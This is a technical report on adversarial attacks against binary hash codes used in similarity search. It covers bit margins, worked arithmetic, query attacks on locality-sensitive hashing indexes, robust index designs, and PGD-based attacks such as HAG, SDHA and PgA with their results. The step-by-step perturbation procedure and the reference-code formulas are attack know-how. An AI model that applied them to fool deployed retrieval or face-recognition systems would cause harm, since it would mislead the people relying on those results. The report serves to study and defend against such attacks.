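# Adversarial attacks on binary hash codes in similarity search, and how to detect or resist them

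## What is a binary hash code, and how is it used to search?

Similarity search finds the items in a large collection that are most like a given one, such as photographs that resemble a query photograph or passages of text relevant to a question. Most current systems use a neural network to convert each item into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of real numbers. Similar items get vectors that are close together. Comparing a query's vector with millions of stored ones takes a lot of memory and arithmetic, so many systems round each vector to a short string of bits, called a binary hash code, and compare the codes instead. An adversarial attack on such a system makes a small, deliberate change to a query that moves its code away from the codes of the items it resembles. The system then returns unrelated items or items the attacker chose.

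*A Survey on Learning to Hash* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes hashing for search, which aims to give near items the same code and only distant items different codes, from conventional hashing in computer science, which tries to avoid giving any two items the same code.

### From a photograph to a list of results

Suppose someone submits a photograph of a husky to an image search service. The network f turns the photograph x into K real numbers, f(x). Hard quantisation then keeps only the sign of each number, giving b = sign(f(x)), a string of K bits, each +1 or −1 (stored on disk as 1 or 0). The service already has a code for every picture in its database, and it compares b with each of these codes by Hamming distance, D, the number of positions in which two codes differ.

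Eight bits are enough to show this.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network output for the query | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Code of the query | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Code of a stored husky | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Code of a stored teapot | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

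The stored husky's code differs from the query's in positions 3 and 6, so D = 2. The teapot's code matches the query's only in positions 4 and 8, so D = 6. The husky therefore comes first in the results.

There is a second way to get the same numbers. Multiply two codes b and b' position by position and add up the products. Every agreement contributes +1 and every disagreement −1, so b·b' = (K − D) − D, and therefore

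D = (K − b·b')/2.

For the husky, the sum is 6 − 2 = 4, so the distance is (8 − 4)/2 = 2. For the teapot, the sum is 2 − 6 = −4, so the distance is (8 + 4)/2 = 6. The identity is useful in mathematics because its right-hand side is still defined when real numbers replace the bits, and it then changes smoothly with them, unlike the count of differing bits. A computer running the search doesn't need the identity, since it can count those bits directly. The identity also implies that reversing every bit of a code changes each distance D to K − D, which Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) use to design an attack in *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*. Reversing the query's code in the example above would put the teapot at distance 2 and the husky at distance 6.

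Rounding discards information. The outputs 0.9 and 0.2 both become +1, although 0.2 is much closer to the boundary where the bit would flip. An output's distance from this boundary is its bit margin, which is important later in this report.

### Three ways to make a code

The simplest method keeps only the sign of each coordinate in an existing embedding, so K equals the number of coordinates. The memory saving can be calculated from *Binary and Scalar Embedding Quantization for Significantly Faster & Cheaper Retrieval*, a 2024 article from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. An embedding of 1,024 four-byte numbers takes up 4,096 bytes. Its signs take up 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, which is one thirty-second of the space. For 250 million items, the memory needed falls from about 954 gigabytes to about 30.

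Some embedding models lose more accuracy than others when their vectors are converted to binary codes. Hugging Face compared models by NDCG@10, a score for the first ten results that is higher when relevant items are near the top. With a re-scoring step added, mxbai-embed-large-v1 kept 96% of its full-precision score, while e5-base-v2 kept only 75%. The article attributes e5-base-v2's loss to its vectors occupying only part of the space available to them.

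Another method uses random planes through the origin. If an embedding v is pictured as an arrow from the origin, each bit records which side of one plane the arrow falls on. To compute a bit, one draws a random vector w, perpendicular to the plane, and takes sign(w·v); K such draws give K bits. Two arrows at an angle θ (in radians) land on the same side of a plane with probability 1 − θ/π. At 30 degrees this probability is 5/6, so two such embeddings differ on average in about 11 of 64 bits, while two at right angles differ on average in 32. In *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (2002), Charikar defined the general property behind the method, which is that the probability of two items receiving the same hash value should equal their similarity. Taking the sign of each coordinate is the special case in which the vectors w point along the coordinate axes instead of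 in random directions.

Random planes don't depend on the data, but deep hashing trains a neural network on it so that similar items receive codes a small Hamming distance apart. *A Survey on Deep Hashing Methods* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method, which replaces the last layer of an image classifier with a "hash layer" of K outputs and takes the sign of each. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (Xiao, Wang and Gao, 2023) writes the training objective as L_S + λL_Q, where λ sets the weight of the second term.

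L_S is the similarity loss. Two training pictures count as similar if they share a class label, and the loss falls as similar pictures move closer in Hamming distance and dissimilar ones move apart. Networks learn by using gradients, but the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. During training, the network therefore replaces the sign function with a smooth one, usually tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and +1. The identity above then gives a distance between these outputs.

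The sign function is used again only at search time, and a network trained to give outputs such as 0.2 would lose a lot of information when they were rounded. The quantisation loss, L_Q, therefore penalises the gap between each output and the bit it will become. In the table, the gap is 0.1 for the first output and 0.8 for the seventh, and the total for all eight is 4.0. Training is meant to push this total towards zero. Luo and colleagues describe another way to reduce the gap, which is to use tanh(βx) and raise β during training so that the smooth curve becomes more like the sign function's jump.

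Hua and Xiao (2026) dropped the penalty in *SPRUCE*, a system for private document search, and found that the outputs still drifted close to ±1. They compared their learned 128-bit codes with the 768 signs of a full embedding, searching by code alone. The learned codes scored between 8% and 62% higher on three of four document collections and 28% lower on the fourth. Their encoder starts from e5-base-v2, the model on which plain signs did badly in Hugging Face's test, so the advantage may well be smaller with other models.

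Code length can strongly affect search accuracy, and the size of the effect depends on the underlying network. *Compact Hypercube Embeddings for Fast Text-based Wildlife Observation Retrieval* (Moummad, Miron and colleagues, 2026) tested searches for wildlife photographs by species name. With an encoder called BioCLIP, the original, full-precision embeddings scored 58.6 out of 100 on mean average precision (defined below), while 256-bit codes scored 55.9 and 128-bit codes only 27.5. With its successor, BioCLIP-2, 256-bit codes were one ninety-sixth the size of the original embeddings but scored higher, at 84.1 against 65.1. Part of that gain presumably comes from the codes' extra training on paired names and photographs.

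### Ranking, lookup and the second stage

A system can search these codes in two ways. The first is to rank the whole database by comparing the query's code with every stored code and returning the items with the smallest distances. This is fast because each comparison takes only a couple of machine operations. Hugging Face found that exhaustive search over binary codes was, on average, about 25 times as fast as full-precision search.

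Alternatively, the system can use the code as an address. It stores each item in a bucket labelled with the item's code, then checks the query's bucket and those whose codes lie within a small radius. The radius has to be small because the number of possible buckets grows quickly. For 64-bit codes, 2,081 lie within distance 2 of a given code, and 43,745 within distance 3. To find more of the true neighbours without widening the radius, some systems keep several tables built with different hash functions and combine the results. Many practical designs mix the approaches, and Wang and colleagues recommend in their survey fetching a modest set of candidates from an index, then ranking them with longer codes.

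Ranking always returns the requested number of items, however far away they are, whereas a lookup within a fixed radius can come back empty. If a query's code has moved a long way, ranking may therefore return a full set of wrong results, while the lookup may return nothing.

With either method, systems commonly use the codes to find a shortlist, then re-rank it using the full-precision features. One of Hugging Face's demonstrations searched 41 million Wikipedia passages this way. It used a 5.2-gigabyte binary index to find 40 candidates, then loaded more precise versions of their embeddings from disk, with eight bits per number. It scored these against the query's unrounded embedding and showed the best ten. Hua and Xiao's servers compare the query with every code and shortlist the documents within a radius fixed in advance for each collection. In collections of 383,000 to 5.42 million documents,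 the median shortlist held between 382 and 1,952 documents, and re-ranking it preserved 95% to 98% of the quality of a full-precision search.

Re-ranking can only reorder the items that the first stage found. If an attack moves the query's code so far that no true neighbour reaches the shortlist, the second stage cannot recover one, even with perfect features, though those features may reveal that something is wrong.

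### Where an attacker can act

One way to attack the search is through its input. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of a photograph before submitting it, so that the network computes a different hash code. An untargeted attack tries to make the search return anything but the true neighbours. A targeted attack tries to make it return items of a class the attacker has chosen. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a husky query that returns a brand of dog food. An attacker can benefit from spoiling their own search because someone else often uses the results to make a decision. Wang and colleagues mention face recognition built on deep hashing, where an altered picture could make the system match a particular person in its database.

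An attacker has a more direct route when the embedding comes from outside the server. In Hua and Xiao's design, the user's own device runs the encoder, and the servers receive only a code, split into two shares so that neither server can read it. This protects the user's privacy, but it leaves the servers with no original text to inspect, and a dishonest device could send any code without finding an input that produces it. Hua and Xiao assume an honest user and curious servers, so they do not try to prevent this.

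The attacker may also plant altered items in the database so that other people's unaltered queries return them. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, distinguishes evasion (fooling a finished model) from poisoning (corrupting the data it depends on), and planted items are closer to poisoning. This report covers altered inputs and altered embeddings.

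### How researchers measure an attack

Experiments set a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to an image, because replacing the husky with an unrelated picture would prove nothing. Under the L-infinity norm, the budget limits the change to any single pixel value. Xiao and colleagues allow a change of 8, about 3% of the usual 0 to 255 scale. Under the L2 norm, the budget limits the size of the whole change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

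In the table, adding 0.15 to the second network output and subtracting 0.25 from the seventh flips both bits. The change measures 0.25 in L-infinity and about 0.29 in L2. It moves the husky from distance 2 to 4 and the teapot from 6 to 4, so the code no longer separates them. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by 8 gives a change of 8 in L-infinity but about 3,100 in L2. A budget on pixels also does not translate directly into one on embeddings, because the network may stretch or shrink the change.

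The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate which change to the input changes the code most. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights, and must work from the system's outputs or build the attack on another model and hope that it carries over. Xiao and colleagues, who study detectors, reserve "white-box" for an attacker who knows about both the weights and the detector. They call an attacker who knows the weights but is unaware of the detector "gray-box", although this attacker is white-box in the usual sense.

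An attack's success is usually measured by how much it lowers mean average precision, or MAP. For one query, each relevant item in the ranked results gets a fraction, which is the share of results up to and including that item that are relevant. The average of these fractions over all relevant items in the database is the average precision, and MAP is its mean over all queries. If the database holds two huskies and a search for huskies ranks them first and third, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. If an attack pushes them down to ninth and tenth, the fractions are 1/9 and 2/10, and the average precision drops to 0.16. Some experiments count only the first thousand results, or only items within a given Hamming radius, so their figures are not directly comparable with the rest.

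In a large database with ten classes of equal size, a random ranking scores a MAP of about 0.1. An attack that lowers MAP to 0.1 has therefore made the search no better than chance, and one that lowers it further makes the search tend to rank irrelevant images above relevant ones. In most of these experiments, "relevant" means only that two images share a class label. Luo and colleagues report the resulting criticism that a system that merely encodes a classifier's predicted label can beat purpose-built hashing methods on MAP, without preserving any finer similarity between images in the same class, such as two huskies.

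## How far can a small change to an embedding move its code?

A bit flips only when the embedding crosses that bit's boundary. The effect of a small change therefore depends on how close the embedding is to these boundaries and whether the attacker knows where they are.

### Bit margins

When a bit is the sign of w·v, its boundary is the hyperplane (the equivalent of a plane in a space of many dimensions) that passes through the origin at right angles to w. The bit margin is the distance from the embedding v to that hyperplane:

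m = |w·v| / ‖w‖.

If the code keeps the signs of the coordinates themselves, each margin is simply the size of a coordinate.

The cheapest way to flip one bit is to move the embedding straight at the hyperplane, by the margin and a hair more. If the hyperplanes are at right angles to one another, as they are for coordinate signs, moving towards one leaves the distance to the others unchanged. By Pythagoras, flipping n bits then takes a change of length

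√(m₁² + m₂² + … + mₙ²),

so an attacker who wants n flips, and doesn't care which, takes the n smallest margins.

Bits with small margins can flip even without an attacker, because harmless edits such as compression can push an image's embedding over a nearby hyperplane. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) describes an image watermark built on random-hyperplane codes of 4 to 12 bits. To allow for these flips, its detector also tries the codes that result from flipping one small-margin bit. For 12-bit codes, the paper sets the threshold for "small" so that 75% of watermarked images have at least one such bit.

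### Random changes and chosen ones

Suppose first that a change is independent of the hyperplanes, as random noise is, and that it turns the embedding by an angle θ. The old and new embeddings span a plane, and a random hyperplane cuts this plane in a line through the origin, with every direction equally likely. The bit flips when this line separates the two embeddings. A line repeats itself after turning π radians, and it separates the embeddings for θ of those radians. Each bit therefore flips with probability θ/π, and on average Kθ/π bits of a K-bit code flip.

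Yossef and colleagues use the same rule to calculate the probability that a change to the embedding flips no bits, which is (1 − θ/π)^K. They note that this is an average over random draws of the hyperplanes, so it gives no guarantee for one fixed set or against someone who adapts the change to that set. An attacker who knows the hyperplanes can target the bits with the smallest margins.

### A worked example with 1,024 bits

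The figures in this example are arithmetic, not measurements. They rest on the following assumptions:

- The query's embedding has length 1 and 1,024 coordinates, which behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/32. The code keeps their signs.
- A true neighbour has cosine 0.8 with the query (an angle of about 37 degrees), and the part of it that doesn't point along the query is also random and Gaussian.
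- Unrelated items have bits that agree with the query's half the time.
- The attacker knows the query's embedding and the boundaries, but not the neighbour's code, and can change the embedding directly.

The neighbour starts about 210 bits from the query, by the θ/π rule. An unrelated item is about 512 bits from the query, give or take 16, and stays at about that distance whatever the attacker does to the query.

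| Change to the query | Length | Bits flipped | Distance to the neighbour | Cosine with the original query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 210 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.27 | 85 | 224 | 0.97 |
| Smallest margins | 0.27 | 512 | 376 | 0.96 |
| Random | 0.45 | 137 | 245 | 0.91 |
| Smallest margins | 0.45 | 699 | 512 | 0.90 |

An attacker can flip half the bits in a code with a change 27% as long as the embedding itself. Each bit records the sign of one value, so the attacker targets the values closest to zero, which need the least change to switch sign. If the values are normally distributed around zero, half of them lie within 0.67 standard deviations of it, and that half holds only 7% of the total squared length. Flipping those bits therefore takes a change of about √0.07, or 27%, of the embedding's length.

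The neighbour still ranks first after the attacker flips half of the query's bits. A coordinate near zero in the query can easily have the opposite sign in the neighbour, so the two codes already differed in many of the small-margin bits. About 173 of their 210 differences are in the half that the attacker flips, and flipping removes them. The other 37 remain and the flips add 339 new ones, for a total of 376. In a collection of a million unrelated items, the nearest would differ from the query in around 436 bits by chance.

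At length 0.35, the neighbour is 436 bits away and starts to rank alongside those strays. At 0.45, the change crosses every margin up to one standard deviation, and the neighbour is 512 bits away, as far as an item picked at random. A random change of the same length leaves it at 245 bits, which barely affects the search.

The altered embedding is still close to the original at full precision, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. Its cosine similarity with the neighbour is about 0.72, compared with roughly 0 for an unrelated item, so a system could still find evidence of a match in the full-precision embeddings.

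An attacker who knows the neighbour's code can make a smaller change to the embedding by skipping the bits where the codes already differ. About 302 flips are then enough to reach 512 differing bits, and the change has a length of only 0.20. The attack is harder for someone who can only alter a photograph's pixels, because they have to find pixels that produce the desired change, and some changes of that length may be impossible to produce through the network.

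### Code length and the spread of the margins

If the code uses 64 random hyperplanes instead of the 1,024 signs, Pythagoras still gives a good estimate of the change needed, because 64 random directions in 1,024 dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. The neighbour starts 13 bits from the query, and an unrelated item starts 32 bits away. The attacker needs a change of length 0.11 to move the neighbour to 32 bits, and the changed query still has a cosine of 0.99 with the original. A random change of the same length flips about two bits and leaves the neighbour at 13.

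The short code can be attacked with a smaller change to the embedding because it has far fewer margins to cross, and each is still about 1/32. With K hyperplanes in d dimensions, the squared margins add up to about K/d, so the length of the change needed to flip a given share of the code grows with √(K/d). Going from 1,024 bits to 64 divides K by 16 and the length by 4. A 256-bit code falls in between, at 0.22.

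Short codes also leave less room for error. Among a million unrelated items with random 64-bit codes, about one lies within 13 bits of the query by chance, so even without an attack, a search may rank an unrelated item as high as the true neighbour.

The spread of the margins also matters. If all 1,024 coordinates have the same size, 1/32, every bit is equally hard to flip. Flipping any half of the bits, chosen without regard to the stored items, puts every item at an average distance of 512, wherever it started. This takes a change of √(512/1,024), or 0.71. No other set of margins makes half the code harder to flip, because the smaller half of the margins can never hold more than half of the squared length. For 64 hyperplanes with equal margins, flipping half the code takes a change of 0.18.

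Quantisation loss, which penalises outputs far from ±1, pushes a deep hashing network towards equal margins. The loss acts on the network's output, however, so a small change in the pixels may still change that output a lot. Real embeddings can also depart from the Gaussian model in ways that make an attack easier. If the vectors occupy only part of the space, as Hugging Face reported of e5-base-v2, some bits are nearly the same for every item. Unrelated items then differ in fewer than half their bits, so fewer flipped bits are needed to make a neighbour look unrelated.

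### Lookup within a small radius

The example assumes that the system ranks the whole database, but a lookup that checks only codes within distance 2 of the query fails after far fewer flips. If a stored near-duplicate has exactly the query's code, three flips put it outside that distance. If it already differs in two bits, one more differing bit is enough. With 64 hyperplanes and the same Gaussian assumptions, crossing the three smallest margins takes a change of length between 0.002 and 0.003, while a random change needs a length of about 0.15 to flip three bits on average.

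Longer codes make this worse because the smallest three margins tend to be smaller when there are more of them. With 1,024 bits, the length of the required change to the embedding drops below 0.0002. Longer codes therefore help a system that ranks by distance but hurt one that needs a near-exact match. The watermark experiments of Yossef and colleagues are consistent with this. After 80 local edits by a generative model, their detector kept 84.8% of its original detections with 8-bit codes and 74.6% with 12-bit codes, although the two settings also differed in other respects.

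Searching within a small Hamming radius is a poor way to find a neighbour at cosine 0.8, because the neighbour's code is 13 bits away, far outside that radius. Practical indexes therefore combine several tables.

### Keeping the hyperplanes secret

All the chosen changes above require the attacker to know where the boundaries are, and everyone knows this when the code is just the signs of the coordinates. A system can hide the boundaries by applying a secret random rotation to every embedding before taking the signs. The rotation preserves all angles, so the search works about as well, but the attacker no longer knows which direction leads to the nearest hyperplane.

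Any change the attacker then makes is random relative to the hyperplanes, and its average effect follows the θ/π rule. An attacker who has the neighbour's embedding can still turn the query directly away from it. In the 1,024-bit example, a change of length 0.45 in that direction puts the neighbour about 360 bits away, compared with 245 bits after a blind change, but still well short of 512.

This protection lasts only while the hyperplanes stay secret. Anyone who collects enough pairs of embeddings and codes can fit the hyperplanes, because each pair shows which side of every hyperplane a known point lies on. An attacker can also learn them from search results, though more slowly. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe this as a general weakness of algorithms that compress data with hidden random numbers. The usual proofs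 assume that the input is independent of those numbers, which is no longer true once someone chooses inputs based on earlier outputs.

Woodruff and Zhou's simplest example is a method that estimates the squared length of a vector x by drawing a secret vector s of n random signs and squaring s·x. If x is chosen independently of s, the result equals the squared length of x on average. But if x happens to equal s, the method returns n² when the right answer is n. They point out that a user who means no harm also breaks this independence by refining each request after seeing the last result.

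### Attacking a secret index through its answers

Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, showed how quickly someone can learn about a search index from its answers. Locality-sensitive hashing uses hash functions that are more likely to give the same value to near items than to distant ones. Random hyperplanes are one example. The paper's version works on strings of d bits. It builds L tables, each of which sorts items into buckets by their bits at k randomly chosen positions. The system collects every item that shares a bucket with the query in at least one table, discards those that differ from the query in more than cr bits, and returns one of the rest, if any remain.

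The index guarantees that if a stored item lies within distance r of the query, the search returns an item within distance cr, except with a small probability δ. A parameter λ sets the number of tables, and δ shrinks exponentially as λ grows. The attacker tries to find a false negative, a query for which the search returns nothing even though a stored item lies within distance r.

The attacker knows the stored items and the settings r, c and λ, but not which positions the tables read. The proof also requires an isolated item z, at least 2cr from every other item. For any query within cr of z, the search must return either z or nothing, so the attacker learns from each answer whether at least one table puts the query and z in the same bucket.

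In outline, the attack repeats one step:

1. Start from a query q somewhat less than r bits from z, which still shares a bucket with z in a few tables.
2. Flip further random bits of q, always away from z, until the distance is cr. By then it almost certainly shares no table with z, and the search returns nothing.
3. Somewhere between those two points, a single flip made z disappear. A binary search finds it. Every table that still held the two together just before that flip must read that bit.
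4. Flip only that bit in the original q. This removes at least one shared table and adds only one to the distance.

After enough rounds, no shared table is left, but q is still within r of z. The number of queries is proportional to log(cr)·λ, whereas trying random queries takes about 1/δ of them, which is exponential in λ.

In the paper's default experiment, with 1,000 items of 300 bits, r = 30, c = 2 and λ = 4, the formulas give about 105 tables that read 31 positions each. A random query at distance 30 from an isolated item should miss all of them about once in 60 tries, so an attacker gains little by choosing queries more carefully. At λ = 20, a random query should miss about once in 650 million tries.

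Read literally, the theorem's conditions allow a positive λ only if the collection holds more than about 10¹⁴ items, so the evidence for collections of ordinary size comes from experiments, and their results are mixed. On random data the attack worked over a range of settings, and for all but the smallest values of λ it needed far fewer queries than random sampling. Kapralov and colleagues also tried it on three real datasets of up to 10,000 items (handwritten digits, web visits and descriptions of mushrooms), where items were less isolated than the proof requires. For most of the datasets they tested, real and synthetic, the attack reliably produced an empty answer only at distances well beyond r, where the index's guarantee does not apply.

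Deep hashing codes are probably also hard to attack, because training gives items of the same class similar codes. An altered query that no longer retrieves one husky image may still retrieve another.

The attack also fails at distance r once λ is moderately large, and Kapralov and colleagues suggest that adding tables may be enough to stop it. They also tested two stronger defences. The first keeps many copies of the index and sends each query to a few of them at random. It did better than a plain index with the same number of hash functions, and often better than one with more. Many of the false negatives the attacker found disappeared when the query was repeated. The second defence adds random noise to a vote among the copies. The attacker learned less from its answers, but it failed more often on honest queries because the noise could produce an empty answer even when every copy had found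 something.

### Search structures that withstand chosen queries

*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem this attack raised. Its strongest guarantee comes from adding tables until there are probably no bad queries left. There are 2^d possible queries of d bits, so if the chance of failing on each one is far below 1 in 2^d, the chance of failing on any of them is small. Each extra batch of tables cuts the failure probability by a constant factor, so reaching that level takes about d times as many tables. With probability at least 0.99, the resulting index answers every possible query correctly, and no sequence of queries can then lead an attacker to a mistake.

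The approach also multiplies memory use by d, which is 64 for 64-bit codes and about a thousand for 1,024-bit codes. Andoni and colleagues themselves call it intractable in high dimensions. Short codes need the least extra memory for this protection, but they are also the easiest to move.

Even a perfect index over codes does not prevent the attack in the worked example. If a change to the embedding has moved the query's code 699 bits, the index will correctly return the items nearest to the moved code. To cover this case, the guarantee has to apply to the embeddings. Andoni and colleagues give such a version, using a fine grid of marker points to represent the infinitely many possible queries. The index is correct at every marker, and every query is close enough to a marker to use that marker's answer.

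In the worked example, the altered query is still about 0.72 from its neighbour, while unrelated items are about 1.34 away. An index of this kind with r = 0.75 and c = 1.5 would have to return something within 1.13, so the attacker would gain nothing from the 699 flips. But its memory use again includes a factor of at least d, and it needs the full-precision embeddings to check distances, so it loses much of the saving that led people to use binary codes.

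The other structures give a weaker guarantee but use fewer resources. They are correct for a fixed number of adaptive queries, Q, because they keep their hidden random choices out of the answers. They usually do this with differential privacy, which adds enough noise to an output that it reveals almost nothing about any one hidden input. Here the hidden inputs are the random choices behind each copy of the index, and about √Q copies are enough, or a thousand for a million queries. But a search has to return an actual item, such as a photograph, and an item with noise added is no longer a valid result.

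Researchers have found several ways around this. *On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching* (2025) counts how many copies of the index find each item, adds noise to the counts and returns the item with the highest noisy count. Its running time grows with the number of items near the query. Andoni and colleagues instead divide the collection into segments and check whether each contains anything near the query. Noise does no harm to this yes-or-no check. They then search every item in a segment where the result was yes.

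They also show that an index can do without the privacy machinery if it picks its answer uniformly at random, with fresh randomness, from all the items within r. Such an answer depends only on the query and the data, so it reveals nothing about the tables. This method needs little extra memory, but it is slow when many items lie between r and cr and few lie within r, which an attacker who controls the collection can arrange. Combining the two ideas removes this weakness. For c = 4, the combined method's search time grows roughly as n^0.46, against n^(1/7) for an ordinary index. With a million items, ignoring constants, that is about 570 steps, compared with about 7 for an ordinary index and about 1,700 for dividing into segments.

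How useful such a structure is depends on how well the operator can keep its randomness secret. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) deals with the opposite problem, finding the item most distant from a query, but its comparison of indexes applies here too. Its own index is correct for all queries at once, so an attacker who sees every random number in it still cannot find a query that fails. Indexes that rely on differential privacy lose their guarantee when their randomness leaks. The paper also attacks an ordinary furthest-neighbour index, using full knowledge of its random projections to choose a query for which the index returns an item much nearer than the true furthest one.

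## How is an input altered so that its code lands far from its neighbours?

An attacker who can only alter a photograph's pixels must find changes that move its hash code in a useful direction. Most attacks on hash codes use much the same method to find these changes, and differ mainly in which code they move the photograph's code away from or towards.

### Why a search is harder to aim at than a classifier

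A classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes. To fool it, an attacker only has to move an image across the nearest class boundary, because every other class is wrong. The attacker also knows from the label which output to lower.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* that a hashing network has no output for a class such as "husky". Its K outputs have meaning only relative to the codes of other images, and the right answer to a query is a whole group of stored images. Pushing one output across its boundary flips one bit, which barely changes the ranking. The altered query's code has to leave the entire cluster of husky codes and end up nearer to unrelated images than to huskies, or a ranked search will still put the huskies first.

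The attacker therefore needs a reference code that stands for what the query should stop resembling. The rest is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for attacking neural networks. With the settings that Wang and colleagues use, and pixel values on the usual 0 to 255 scale, it works like this:

1. Add random noise to the photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 8.
2. For each pixel value, calculate whether raising or lowering it would take the network's output further from the reference code.
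3. Move every pixel value by 1 in that direction.
4. If a value is now more than 8 from where it started, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times.

Step 2 uses the network's continuous outputs instead of the bits, as in training. A targeted attack follows the same procedure, but picks a code from the target class and reduces the distance to it.

### Choosing the code to move away from

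The earliest of these attacks, hash adversary generation (HAG), dates from 2018, and its journal paper is *Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search* (2020). HAG moves the query's code away from its original value. Reversing every bit of a K-bit code would turn each distance D into K − D, so the nearest items would become the furthest. However, relevant items that started more than K/2 bits away would become nearer. With 64-bit codes, for example, a relevant item 40 bits away would end up 24 bits away.

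SDHA, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2021, moves the query away from the relevant images as a group. Wang and colleagues object that it ignores the irrelevant images. If the codes for huskies and teapots have the same bit in some position, flipping that bit in the query's code moves the query away from both and doesn't change their order in the results.

Wang and colleagues instead propose PgA (pharos-guided attack), which first computes a "pharos code" b\*, the code that is as close as possible to those of the relevant items and as far as possible from those of the irrelevant ones. It then runs PGD on the image to maximise the distance between the image's code and b\*.

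Write p for the code of a relevant item and n for the code of an irrelevant one. The pharos code minimises

J(b) = average of w·D(b, p) − average of w·D(b, n),

where the weight w is larger for relevant items that share more labels with the query, and is 1 for every irrelevant item. There are 2^K candidate codes, far too many to try, but the answer has a closed formula:

b\* = sign(average of w·p − average of w·n).

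The proof starts by replacing each distance with (K − b·b′)/2, which turns J(b) into a constant minus half the sum of bₖcₖ over all positions k, where cₖ is the k-th entry of the difference inside the brackets. Each bit appears in only one term, so the bits can be chosen independently. The sum is largest when each bit has the same sign as its cₖ, which makes every nonzero term positive. Where cₖ is zero, either bit value works.

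Wang and colleagues write the formula as a double sum over all pairs of relevant and irrelevant items. This is equivalent, because the double sum is the difference between the averages multiplied by the number of pairs. Yuan and colleagues use an almost identical formula for what they call a "mainstay code", with a slightly different measure of how many labels two images share.

### A worked example with four bits

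Suppose the database holds three huskies and two teapots, and the query is a husky with the code + + + +. All weights are 1.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky A | + | + | − | + |
| Husky B | + | − | − | + |
| Husky C | + | + | + | + |
| Teapot A | − | + | − | − |
| Teapot B | − | + | + | + |
| Husky average | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Teapot average | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
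| Difference | 2 | −2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Pharos code | + | − | − | + |

The irrelevant items change bit 2 of the pharos code. Most huskies have a plus there, so a majority vote among the huskies alone would give a plus. But both teapots have a plus too, so a plus is, if anything, a sign of a teapot, and the pharos code therefore has a minus.

The ideal code for each attack is the reverse of its reference code. For HAG, this is − − − −, the reverse of the query's code. For an attack that considers only the relevant items, such as SDHA, it is − − + −, the reverse of the huskies' majority vote. For PgA, it is − + + −. The next table gives each code's distance to the stored items.

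| | Unaltered query | HAG | Relevant items only | PgA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Husky B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Husky C | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Teapot A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Teapot B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Husky average minus teapot average | −1 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |

With HAG's code, Husky B still ranks above Teapot B. The other two codes place both teapots above the huskies. PgA's code leaves the widest gap possible with four bits between the two groups, although it is not the furthest from the huskies.

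These are ideal codes, and a real attack may not reach them within its limit on pixel changes. PgA therefore concentrates on the bits that still need to flip. It stops pushing on a bit once the network's output for that bit is well past zero on the side opposite the pharos code, and pushes hardest on the bits that still agree most strongly with that code.

### Results on undefended models

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on three collections of photographs: FLICKR-25K (25,000 images), NUS-WIDE (about 196,000) and MS-COCO (about 123,000). Two photographs count as similar if they share at least one label. The hashing model was built on AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (the L-infinity budget). The MAP figures are percentages calculated over the first 5,000 results.

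| NUS-WIDE | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered queries | 74.99 | 76.72 | 77.84 |
| HAG | 14.55 | 14.32 | 14.07 |
| SDHA | 17.09 | 15.36 | 14.87 |
| PgA | 11.81 | 11.53 | 11.69 |

Code length makes almost no difference to these attacks. In the earlier arithmetic, longer codes needed a larger change to the embedding, but the attacks change pixels, and a budget of 8/255 seems more than enough at any of these lengths.

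SDHA is slightly weaker than HAG on NUS-WIDE but stronger on FLICKR-25K and MS-COCO. At 32 bits, HAG lowers MAP on FLICKR-25K from 81.35% to 24.37%, SDHA to 19.63% and PgA to 15.18%. On MS-COCO, HAG lowers MAP from 57.93% to 13.59%, SDHA to 12.36% and PgA to 9.41%. In their own comparison, Yuan and colleagues also found that neither HAG nor SDHA was consistently stronger on NUS-WIDE, while their mainstay-code attack lowered MAP to about 12%, close to PgA's result.

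The differences between the attacks are small compared with the damage they all do. This is clearest on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and one label per image, so chance would give a score of about 10%. With 64-bit codes, the search scored 79.64% on unaltered queries, 1.60% under HAG, 0.55% under SDHA and 0.48% under PgA.

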